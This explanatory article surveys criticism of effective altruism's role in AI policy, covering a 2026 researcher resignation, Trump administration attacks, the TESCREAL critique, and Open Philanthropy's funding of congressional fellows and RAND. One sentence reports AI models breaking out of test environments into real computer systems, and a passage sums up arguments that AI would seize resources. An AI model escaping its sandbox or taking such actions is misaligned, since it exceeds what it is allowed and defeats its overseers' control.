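# Critics' accounts of effective altruism in AI policy: TESCREAL, the "doomer" lobby and the funding investigations

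## What is effective altruism's part in AI policy, and who objects to it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. Its donors have funded much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), and many of its members work at the companies that build the most advanced systems. Critics have attacked that role since at least 2023. Some think EA exaggerates the danger of AI, while others think it is too close to the people creating the danger. In September 2026 the Trump administration began to campaign against EA by name.

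### The events of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced on the social platform X that he was resigning. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and its chief rival, OpenAI, and wrote that the two "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.) The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising legislation to pause AI development.

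AI companies have often talked about the dangers of their own products, and sceptics have seen this as advertising. Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt". The timing of his departure supports his denial, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

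AI safety was already in the news when Coxon posted the thread. Over the summer, both companies had disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. In July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible later. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that they were not asking for an immediate slowdown. Semafor reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented, writing that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions".

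On Saturday 12 September Amodei went further and called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him. By Monday the shares of chip makers and other companies that depend on AI spending were falling, and President Trump had begun posting.

Trump posted six times that day, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax. He compared it to global warming and the investigation of his ties to Russia, alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the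 Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump had opposed AI regulation for years; treating the safety debate as a personal attack was new.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, identified the conspiracy as effective altruism. That Monday one of its accounts on X posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

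The Pentagon's post, which *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) called "seemingly unprompted", followed an earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February 2026 the company had refused to lift all restrictions on military use of its models, and Michael accused Amodei of having a "God complex". *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026) described Michael as leading the fight with the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement on the dispute, reproduced in the EA Forum post *Department of War*, accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". Some coverage in September mixed Hegseth's words with the new posts, but his statement came from the earlier dispute, which was about who decides how the military uses AI and had little to do with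 human extinction.

### From global poverty to AI

EA began as a charity movement. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar. A sister project, 80,000 Hours, applied the same reasoning to choosing a career. The movement adopted the name "effective altruism" in 2011, after what Quillette (2023) described as two months of brainstorming and polling. The name replaced "do-gooder" and was chosen over alternatives including "Effective Utilitarian Community". During the 2010s the movement spread through universities and online forums, attracting people mostly through causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

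EA's membership is narrow. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which about 70% leaned left, 69% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. This profile makes EA an easy target for a Republican administration, but it has no bearing on whether EA's members are right about AI.

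Part of the movement then turned towards longtermism, the view that protecting people who may live in the far future should be a main moral priority now. On this view, reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, can do more good than conventional charity. Suppose that 100 billion people could still be born if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 100,000 lives on average, and few donors could save that many by buying mosquito nets. The calculation works only if possible people count as much as living ones and somebody can tell when a risk has fallen by one in a million. Many critics reject both assumptions.

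34th Street (2026) reports that longtermists were worried about engineered and natural pandemics as early as 2014, and that EA donors put $40 million into preparedness research before COVID-19. AI later replaced pandemics as longtermists' main concern. They fear that people will build systems more capable than themselves without knowing how to control them, and will be unable to undo the mistake. Not everyone in EA adopted these priorities. Berkey, an early effective altruist whom 34th Street interviewed, observed that global poverty becomes "a rounding error" from a longtermist standpoint, and found himself far from the movement's centre.

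Most of the money behind this turn came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, the main funders of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so earlier criticism uses the old name. Its grants have paid for technical research on AI safety, work at the think tank RAND, and a Horizon Institute for Public Service fellowship that places technology specialists in government offices.

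The other famous fortune was Sam Bankman-Fried's. New Humanist recounts that MacAskill met him in 2012, when he was a physics student, and persuaded him to earn as much as he could and give it away. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was worth an estimated $26.5 billion at his peak, and gave heavily to EA causes. In 2022 a political action committee he had set up put $11 million behind Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate for Congress in Oregon who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on existential risk. One voter called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds", according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022). Suspicion of EA money in politics thus predates FTX's bankruptcy that November and Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud a year later.

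The conviction did lasting harm to the name. A Compact essay hostile to the movement observed that many effective altruists renounced the label afterwards but kept the ideas. This makes EA's influence harder to measure, because since 2022 people who share all the beliefs and friendships of effective altruists have had as good a reason to deny being one as people who never were.

### EA-funded and EA-identified

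People in this dispute often confuse "EA-funded" with "EA-identified". An organisation is EA-funded if a donor tied to EA has paid for it, whatever its staff believe. A person is EA-identified if they call themselves an effective altruist.

An organisation can receive EA funding without being part of the movement. In 2017 Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million, a grant that Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, cites as an example of EA's reach. The grant made OpenAI an EA-funded organisation, but hardly anyone would infer that Altman is an effective altruist or that ChatGPT is an EA project.

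Yet critics freely make that inference about smaller groups, such as Humans First, which campaigns on AI safety among conservatives. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a part in the group's origins, and that some of Trump's allies have wondered whether it is "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign hiding big-money interests. But more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking Trump to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. Bannon is not an effective altruist, and his signature is evidence of his own views, whoever helped start the group.

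Defenders make the opposite mistake when they assume that a person or company that doesn't use the label has no connection to the movement. Anthropic is the usual example. Scribner reports that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. Scribner also reports that many of the company's early staff and funders had deep EA ties, as *Time* magazine established.

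### Who objects

Effective altruism's critics in AI policy fall into three groups, whose accusations partly conflict. One group accuses it of inventing a danger, another of stifling an industry, and the third of helping to build the AI systems it warns about.

AI ethics researchers want attention on the harms AI does now, such as discrimination by automated systems, the exploitation of data labelers, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They think talk of extinction draws money and lawmakers' attention away from those harms, and flatters the companies by making their products sound all-powerful. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied that the hypothetical risks it described came from longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. Gebru and the philosopher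 Émile Torres later traced that ideology to eugenics under the acronym TESCREAL. Writers on the left who are not AI researchers share much of this hostility. The technology critic Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, treated EA and the movement for faster AI development as two versions of the same Silicon Valley "techno-utopianism, inflated egos, and greed". Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, ridiculed the administration's campaign as a right-wing conspiracy theory, but argued that EA's real excesses are far worse than doom-saying. These critics generally want more regulation of AI companies.

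Some of the objectors are investors and officials who oppose regulation. The best known is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI and crypto czar and still advises him. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his charge that EA billionaires were paying for public hostility to AI through a "doomer industrial complex". "Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. Sacks also accuses companies such as Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that they talk about safety to get rules that hurt their competitors. The administration's own case rests more on China and the economy. Officials argue that a slowdown would give China the lead and might also sink a stock market that AI shares have held up. These arguments do not fit together well, since Sacks thinks Anthropic wants regulation because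 it would profit, while Trump asked on 14 September why AI companies would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

This camp has money and organisation of its own. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project and so is a party to the dispute, collected more than 10,000 posts on X that attacked AI safety and its advocates. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) shows nine separate lines of attack, including the description of EA as a "doomer cult", all rising sharply in frequency straight after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to Leading the Future, a political group that the firm helps to fund. Others had no known link to the industry. We would expect a sudden rise from a coordinated campaign, but also from many people reacting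 to the biggest AI story of the year, and the counts cannot distinguish the two.

Safety advocates who distrust the AI companies think that the danger is real and that EA has made it worse. Holly Elmore, a former EA organiser who went on to lead PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models, has argued for years that the movement is too friendly with the laboratories. It is undisputed that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI money when the company was small, and that effective altruists have since taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacks accuses Open Philanthropy of trying to stop AI, but some of the people most afraid of AI see it as one of the funders that got AI started. Nolan and Forlini explain that many of the effective altruists who took these jobs believe both that AI could do enormous good and that careful people must be involved in developing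 it. Campaigners for a pause think these people have lent their reputations to a race that Coxon, after three years inside it, called gambling with human lives.

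## What does "TESCREAL" claim, and does the argument hold?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres accuse effective altruists of helping to start the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), out of beliefs that they trace to eugenics. Campaigners for a pause instead accuse effective altruists of joining that race. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but there is no agreed definition, a point that Gebru and Torres emphasize.

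Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They coined it in 2023 while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics for the magazine Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. They did so partly for convenience, because they were writing a paper on why companies want AGI and kept having to list seven long words, as Torres explained that June in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The journal *First Monday* published the paper in April 2024 (volume 29, number 4), after newspapers and magazines had already taken up the term.

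### The seven ideologies

The fullest published reply came in June 2024 from the writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to EA. Brennan defines the seven in a line each, and the definitions are close to common usage:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance with far longer lives or new senses.
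- Extropianism, which grew from the philosopher Max More's principles, looks forward to settling space and to "posthuman" minds very unlike ours.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, is so close to extropianism that Brennan calls the two near-synonyms; the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a *Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010.
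- Rationalism here means the community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members try to form truer beliefs and make better decisions.
- Effective altruism is the charity movement itself, and longtermism is the concern for far-future people that part of it took up.

### The argument in five steps

Gebru and Torres worked from the writings of leading figures, from investigative reporting on money and connections, and from histories of eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarised the paper section by section. The argument runs as follows:

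1. The seven ideologies form one bundle. They have common ancestors and many of the same members. They also share a quasi-religious expectation of paradise or apocalypse, a preoccupation with IQ, and a set of very rich backers.
2. The bundle descends from Anglo-American eugenics. Francis Galton and the "first wave" of eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. A "second wave" arose in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within a single generation, and the bundle is an example of it.
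3. The bundle drives the race to AGI. Its followers hope for a machine that will bring about utopia, and billionaires sympathetic to that hope, among them Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz, have put tens of billions of dollars behind the bundle.
4. Talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability. A company that claims to be guarding humanity's future can distract the public from the harm its products and labour practices do now.
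5. Engineers should build systems for defined tasks instead. Nobody can design proper tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

The steps of this argument need different kinds of evidence, and the last two could be true even if the first two were false. Readers often accept or reject them all together.

### One bundle or seven

Shared ancestry is weak evidence of shared belief. Baptists and Catholics have fifteen centuries of church history in common and still disagree about the pope's authority. Shared membership is better evidence, and Gebru and Torres can point to plenty of it, since figures such as Musk and Sam Altman fit several of the seven categories. But that is much weaker evidence about the beliefs of someone like Berkey, the early effective altruist who was put off by longtermism, another of the seven. Brennan reports that effective altruists quite often accept the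 arguments for worrying about AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh went further in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (June 2023), calling the concept a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with contradictory tenets. Hughes is a left-wing transhumanist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which favours both human enhancement and progressive politics. He and Sennesh discussed what is wrong with the acronym again in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?*

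Calling TESCREAL a conspiracy theory is too strong, because people can share a bundle of ideas without plotting together, and even Brennan grants that the concept describes something real. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely decide the course of the future, and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of AGI forecasting, doesn't use the acronym but similarly concludes that people who disagree about when AGI will come, and whether it will be good, share commitments that owe much to the singularitarian movement. This supports a smaller claim than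 the paper's, because it traces the shared commitments mainly to one of the seven ideologies.

Gebru and Torres can answer the charge of lumping people together, because they acknowledge that many people working on AGI do not hold these views, or do not realise how close they are to people who do. Their claim is about what drives the field, and individuals may vary. But they also use "TESCREAList" for people who seem to endorse any or all of the seven ideologies. If endorsing one is enough, the label covers both a donor who buys malaria nets and an enthusiast who hopes to live for ever, so calling someone a TESCREAList gives readers almost no information about which of the seven that person believes in.

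### The charge of eugenics

The link to eugenics is strongest for transhumanism. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in a 1957 essay, openly supported eugenics when it was becoming hard to defend in public. Effective altruism is linked indirectly, through shared members, donors and interests. Its first project was to send money to the world's poorest people, many of whose children would otherwise die of malaria. That is roughly the opposite of what Galton's followers wanted, which was fewer children from people they considered unfit.

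Even if the whole TESCREAL genealogy is correct, it doesn't refute longtermism. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers, reports that some on the ethics side think these origins undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment work. Philosophers call this inference the genetic fallacy, which means judging an idea by its origins rather than by whether it is true. Galton also gave statistics the idea of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation because it came from him. The same method can be used against anyone. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, traces the critics' own talk of secular religion to Christian theological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century. That genealogy, if correct, doesn't refute Gebru and Torres either.

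Gebru and Torres's best reply is that the old eugenicists' attitudes survive among their intellectual descendants. Modern enthusiasts for human enhancement say they don't share those prejudices. Gebru and Torres call this dubious, quoting offensive statements by prominent figures and noting support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and IQ they regard as scientific racism. *The Guardian* added to the evidence in 2024, when it reported that a self-described "liberal eugenicist" had attended a conference at a venue that rationalists and effective altruists use. This evidence concerns what people believe now rather than where their ideas came from, and it would matter a great deal if it were true of the movement generally.

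The paper says that discriminatory attitudes are "pervasive" in the community. Quotations from leaders show that some influential people held ugly views and that others tolerated them, but establishing that such attitudes are pervasive would require something like a survey. Brennan's essay, the most thorough reply to the paper, does not address the eugenics charge, which appears in the paper's subtitle. In May 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account highly polemical and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which is true but does not address the missing strands.

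Scholars still build on the charge. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, starts from the TESCREAL bundle and argues that the "humanity" its followers hope to save leaves out Black and other marginalised people. This criticism could hold even without the link to Galton. One could test it by looking at whom safety researchers consult and which harms they measure.

### Builders and doomers

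TESCREAL is used to explain both the people racing to build AGI and the people trying to stop them, so the theory may be very powerful or may explain nothing. Torres argues for the first reading in Truthdig. On this account, the bundle's followers wanted abundance, immortality and trillions of descendants in space, and they saw superintelligent AGI as the quickest way to get them. As AGI came closer, some of them began to fear that it would kill everyone first. The paper calls utopia and doom "two sides of the same coin". *Whose Safety?* adds that fear of the apocalypse makes members keener to develop AGI before anyone else does.

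There certainly are people like this, including many of the effective altruists who took jobs at AI companies. Gebru and Torres give a better account of people who think AGI could destroy the world but work on it anyway than the cynical alternative does, that the fear is only marketing.

The TESCREAL argument explains the whole AGI race less well. Brennan points out that many people working on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. Companies also have an obvious reason to want a machine that can do most paid work, and governments are competing with rivals. If every longtermist had changed their mind in 2024, it is hard to believe that Meta, Google or the Chinese laboratories would have closed their AGI projects. These ideologies may help explain why a few people founded companies to pursue AGI when hardly anyone else took it seriously, but money and competition are enough to keep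 the race going.

The debate over halting AI research is also awkward for the theory. Torres supports a moratorium, possibly a permanent one, and so on the most important policy question agrees with Yudkowsky, a supposed leader of the bundle, and disagrees with Andreessen, another supposed member. Torres has condemned Yudkowsky for proposing a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that develop AI in defiance of it, but Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce Torres's moratorium without a similar threat.

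### A cosmist attacks effective altruism

Ben Goertzel should fit the TESCREAL label as well as anyone, since he has spent much of his career trying to build AGI and wrote the cosmists' manifesto. Yet on 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Goertzel (2026) attacked effective altruism in terms the White House could have used. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, he wrote that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had entered the industry with his mind made up and then chosen his moment with an organised network behind him, rather than an ordinary programmer frightened by the work.

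Goertzel offered three pieces of evidence. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received EA grants. According to the Capital Research Center's reading of tax filings, he received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip", since the records no longer seem to be public. And 80,000 Hours had for years advised young people to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change them from within. If all this is right, Coxon was once EA-funded and probably worried about AI before he trained a large model, but that doesn't show that anyone organised his resignation. Goertzel's only support for that claim is the timing, and people who resign in protest generally choose a moment when others will notice.

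The post is also a test of the bundle, because in it someone from one part denounces another. Goertzel disagrees about more than tactics. He rejects the moral core of longtermism, finding it "unpleasantly weird" to let trillions of future minds outweigh the eight billion people alive today. He also describes, without endorsing them, two arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that underlie much of the fear of AI. The first is that a very intelligent system could have any goal. The second is that almost any goal, pursued hard enough, would lead the system to seize resources and remove obstacles.

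Gebru and Torres could fairly call this a disagreement within one group. Goertzel and Coxon both expect AGI and think it will determine humanity's future, which most people outside their circles did not believe when either man started. But we cannot infer from someone's membership in that group whether they think AI should slow down, give future people great moral weight, or expect a superintelligence to be hostile. A senator who has to vote on a pause needs to know those things.

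### Safety talk and defined tasks

The fourth step is about how companies behave and doesn't depend on ancestry. Jaiswal quotes the paper's complaint that firms pose as guardians of the future "while simultaneously creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the related argument that stories of salvation and catastrophe together make AGI look urgent and unavoidable, and so justify leaving control of it to a few.

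The claim that safety talk lets companies get away with harm fits the events of September 2026 badly in one respect, since Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown did little to protect his company from the president. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that a slowdown does nothing for a data worker or user whom a company has already harmed, and that a company may welcome limits on future models while resisting liability for current ones. The paper gives examples of such harm. To prove the claim about safety talk, one would also want cases in which a company escaped a rule or penalty by pointing to the risk of extinction.

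The paper's best argument is the one for building systems for defined tasks. A hospital can test software that reads mammograms on thousands of scans whose outcomes it already knows. No equivalent test exists for a system with unlimited uses. Gebru and Torres conclude in the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". One may object that partial tests are better than none, that millions of people already find general-purpose models useful, and that a narrow system, such as one that designs viruses, can also be dangerous. These objections limit the argument but do not defeat it. Yudkowsky is an unexpected ally here, since his case for a halt also begins from the premise that nobody knows how to make such a system safe.

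The recommendation doesn't depend on the claim about eugenics either. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) urges researchers to pursue several specific goals at once, because a vague aim makes for bad science and leaves the public no say in what the research is for. In Europe, the watchdog AlgorithmWatch has criticised longtermism without using the TESCREAL label. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to optimists who hail AI as humanity's saviour and to pessimists who treat it as an existential threat, arguing that both neglect the question of who is responsible for the systems in use. They say they take long-term risks seriously but disagree with the analysis. A longtermist can answer that criticism on its merits, by showing how work on extreme risks would make companies more accountable, whereas an accusation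 of eugenics makes a useful argument much harder.

### Ends, means and Torres's case in 2026

Torres was a longtermist before becoming the movement's best-known opponent, and has long worried that longtermism can be used to excuse anything. If the end is paradise, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table for protecting and preserving this end?" The evidence includes notorious thought experiments. Bostrom has argued that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the certain death of many living people. Yudkowsky has argued that torturing one person would be better than putting dust specks in the eyes of an unimaginably large number.

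Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every school discuss repugnant cases, and that effective altruists treat the conclusions about tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve. Most effective altruists stop short of the most extreme conclusions, which they call "getting off the crazy train", though Brennan admits that they have trouble explaining why they stop where they do. Brennan's better point is that people who fear AI seldom rely on tiny probabilities. They think the catastrophe is fairly likely and will come within decades. Someone who expects it to kill them and their children can object without relying on longtermism, and the dispute with Torres is then mostly about the facts.

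Sam Bankman-Fried remains the hard case. Goertzel wrote that Bankman-Fried had used the welfare of future people as an excuse for crime, and that his link with EA was "not a coincidence". Three days later, Torres (2026) made much the same charge in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, even though Goertzel is a leading cosmist and Torres helped to put cosmism in the TESCREAL acronym. Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains some wrongdoers. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because the movement had advised Bankman-Fried on his career, a closer link than most movements have with their wrongdoers.

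Torres now calls EA "a dangerous cult", and the 2026 case relies heavily on accusations of hypocrisy. According to Torres, William MacAskill and others promoted a false picture of Bankman-Fried's frugality. MacAskill also told a television audience that he gave away half his income, but did not mention a $10 million budget for publicising his book, a figure Torres attributes to a whistleblower at a public relations firm. The parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism bought what Torres calls a castle in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million. These are fair criticisms, because effective altruists ask to be judged by how well they spend money, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

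Torres predicts in the title that Anthropic's stock market listing will send billions of dollars to EA, arguing that Anthropic is "basically an EA organization" and that Amodei, its chief executive, was among the first effective altruists. Amodei has not identified as one. The prediction could still come true, because shareholders with ties to the movement can donate to it regardless of how he identifies.

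Some people who fear superintelligence also object to effective altruism's closeness to Anthropic. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argued in November that the movement had become too friendly with AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and called on humanists to take the lead. The complaint about handing over the future resembles what Torres has said about posthuman utopias since 2023, but Williams can make it without tracing the origins of the movement's ideas.

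## Did Open Philanthropy's money steer AI policy in Washington?

In October 2023 Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI specialists in the congressional offices and federal agencies that were working out how to regulate AI. His reporting shifted the argument about effective altruism from its beliefs to its funding. Over the next four months he published further stories in Politico on the think tank RAND, on fellowships that AI companies help to fund, and on lobbying by groups that fear an AI catastrophe.

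The charge combines the claims that Open Philanthropy hid its spending, changed the rules, and pushed the present harms of AI off the agenda. Each claim needs separate evidence because any one could be true without the others.

### The fellows

According to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), more than a dozen fellows were at work when Bordelon's first story appeared. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation, and each of the three senators had a fellow working on AI or something close to it. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing scheme for AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two of the committees that would write any AI law. Bordelon tied the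 fellows to "a powerful influence network" that wanted Washington to concentrate on long-term risks.

Lazzaro went further and described the influence as covert and an example of "Silicon Valley forces" working on government from within. But Open Philanthropy's interests are not necessarily the same as the technology industry's.

The practice is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and nonprofits lend people to the government while continuing to pay them. Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) call this "governing by assignment" and describe it as federal agencies' response to a severe shortage of experts. Lazzaro reports that the Act also covers fellows on Capitol Hill.

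The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits and places the fellows. Open Philanthropy set up the programme and gave almost $3 million for its 2022 class, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). In autumn 2025 the Washington Examiner put the seed money at $2.9 million and reported a further $11.8 million in 2023 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*).

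### Horizon's defence

Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon, explained the programme to the Chronicle a month after Bordelon's story. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online. They then talk to offices that might want them, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said that fellows and their hosts choose what to work on, and that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policies. He described "a really hands-off relationship" with Open Philanthropy. Horizon has also said it does not screen applicants for ideology.

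This answers the suspicion that Open Philanthropy tells fellows what to do, but a donor who wants more people in government worrying about AI doesn't need to instruct them if the applicants are already worried. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher with EA ties, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably come across them. A programme that recruits for AI expertise could therefore take in many people with EA ties without looking for them.

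It is unclear how far this happened. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays opposing the apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. The Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices that had taken fellows, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has too. This is good evidence that Horizon isn't a Democratic operation, though either party can employ people who fear AI.

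Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks it is improper for the fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, whatever their beliefs and even if the funder never contacts them. Judges recuse themselves from cases on the same principle. If Congress adopted this principle, it would have to apply it to many other fellowships too.

### Fellowships that AI companies help to pay for

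The American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI fellows in the Senate in 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's funding, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, which summarised another Politico story. Politico found the corporate funding unusual because the government and scientific foundations pay for most of the association's other technology fellowships.

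Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) listed Heinrich's and Rounds's offices among those that took these fellows. So in autumn 2023, two of the senators closest to AI legislation each had one adviser whose salary came from a donor worried about AI and another whose salary came partly from companies that build or supply it. If paying an adviser's salary buys influence, each senator's two advisers probably gave conflicting advice at least some of the time.

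TechCongress, an older programme, has placed more people than Horizon. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counted 130 fellows, of whom 35 had become permanent congressional staff. The programmes are not fully separate, since Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, a profile in a database of charitable grants.

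Congress accepts this free help because it has few experts of its own. As of October 2026, no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to Irwin (2026) in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, which covered one Republican's effort to hire the first. Companies often fill the gap with briefings, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, which put the previous year's lobbying spending at $26 million for Meta, $16.5 million for Google and $6 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together. The shortage supports both sides of the argument, because an office that turned down a Horizon fellow might well have had no specialist at all, but the only person in an office who understands a subject has a great deal of influence over it.

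### RAND and Executive Order 14110

RAND has done research for the US government for more than 75 years and predates effective altruism. Its main connection to the movement is Jason Matheny, who became chief executive in July 2022. Matheny had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, and had then led White House policy on technology and national security. While running RAND, he also served on Horizon's advisory board and on the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

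Open Philanthropy gave RAND $18.5 million in three gifts, each for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists the first gift as $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny used for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the second as $10.5 million that October. The third, in 2024, was $2.5 million.

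On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and how they protected those models from theft. Matheny had told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed" a key executive action due the following week. In December Bordelon reported that RAND employees had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, which contained the reporting rules. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that the House science committee then wrote to the federal standards agency, which had to carry out part of the order, with concerns about the influence of groups such as RAND.

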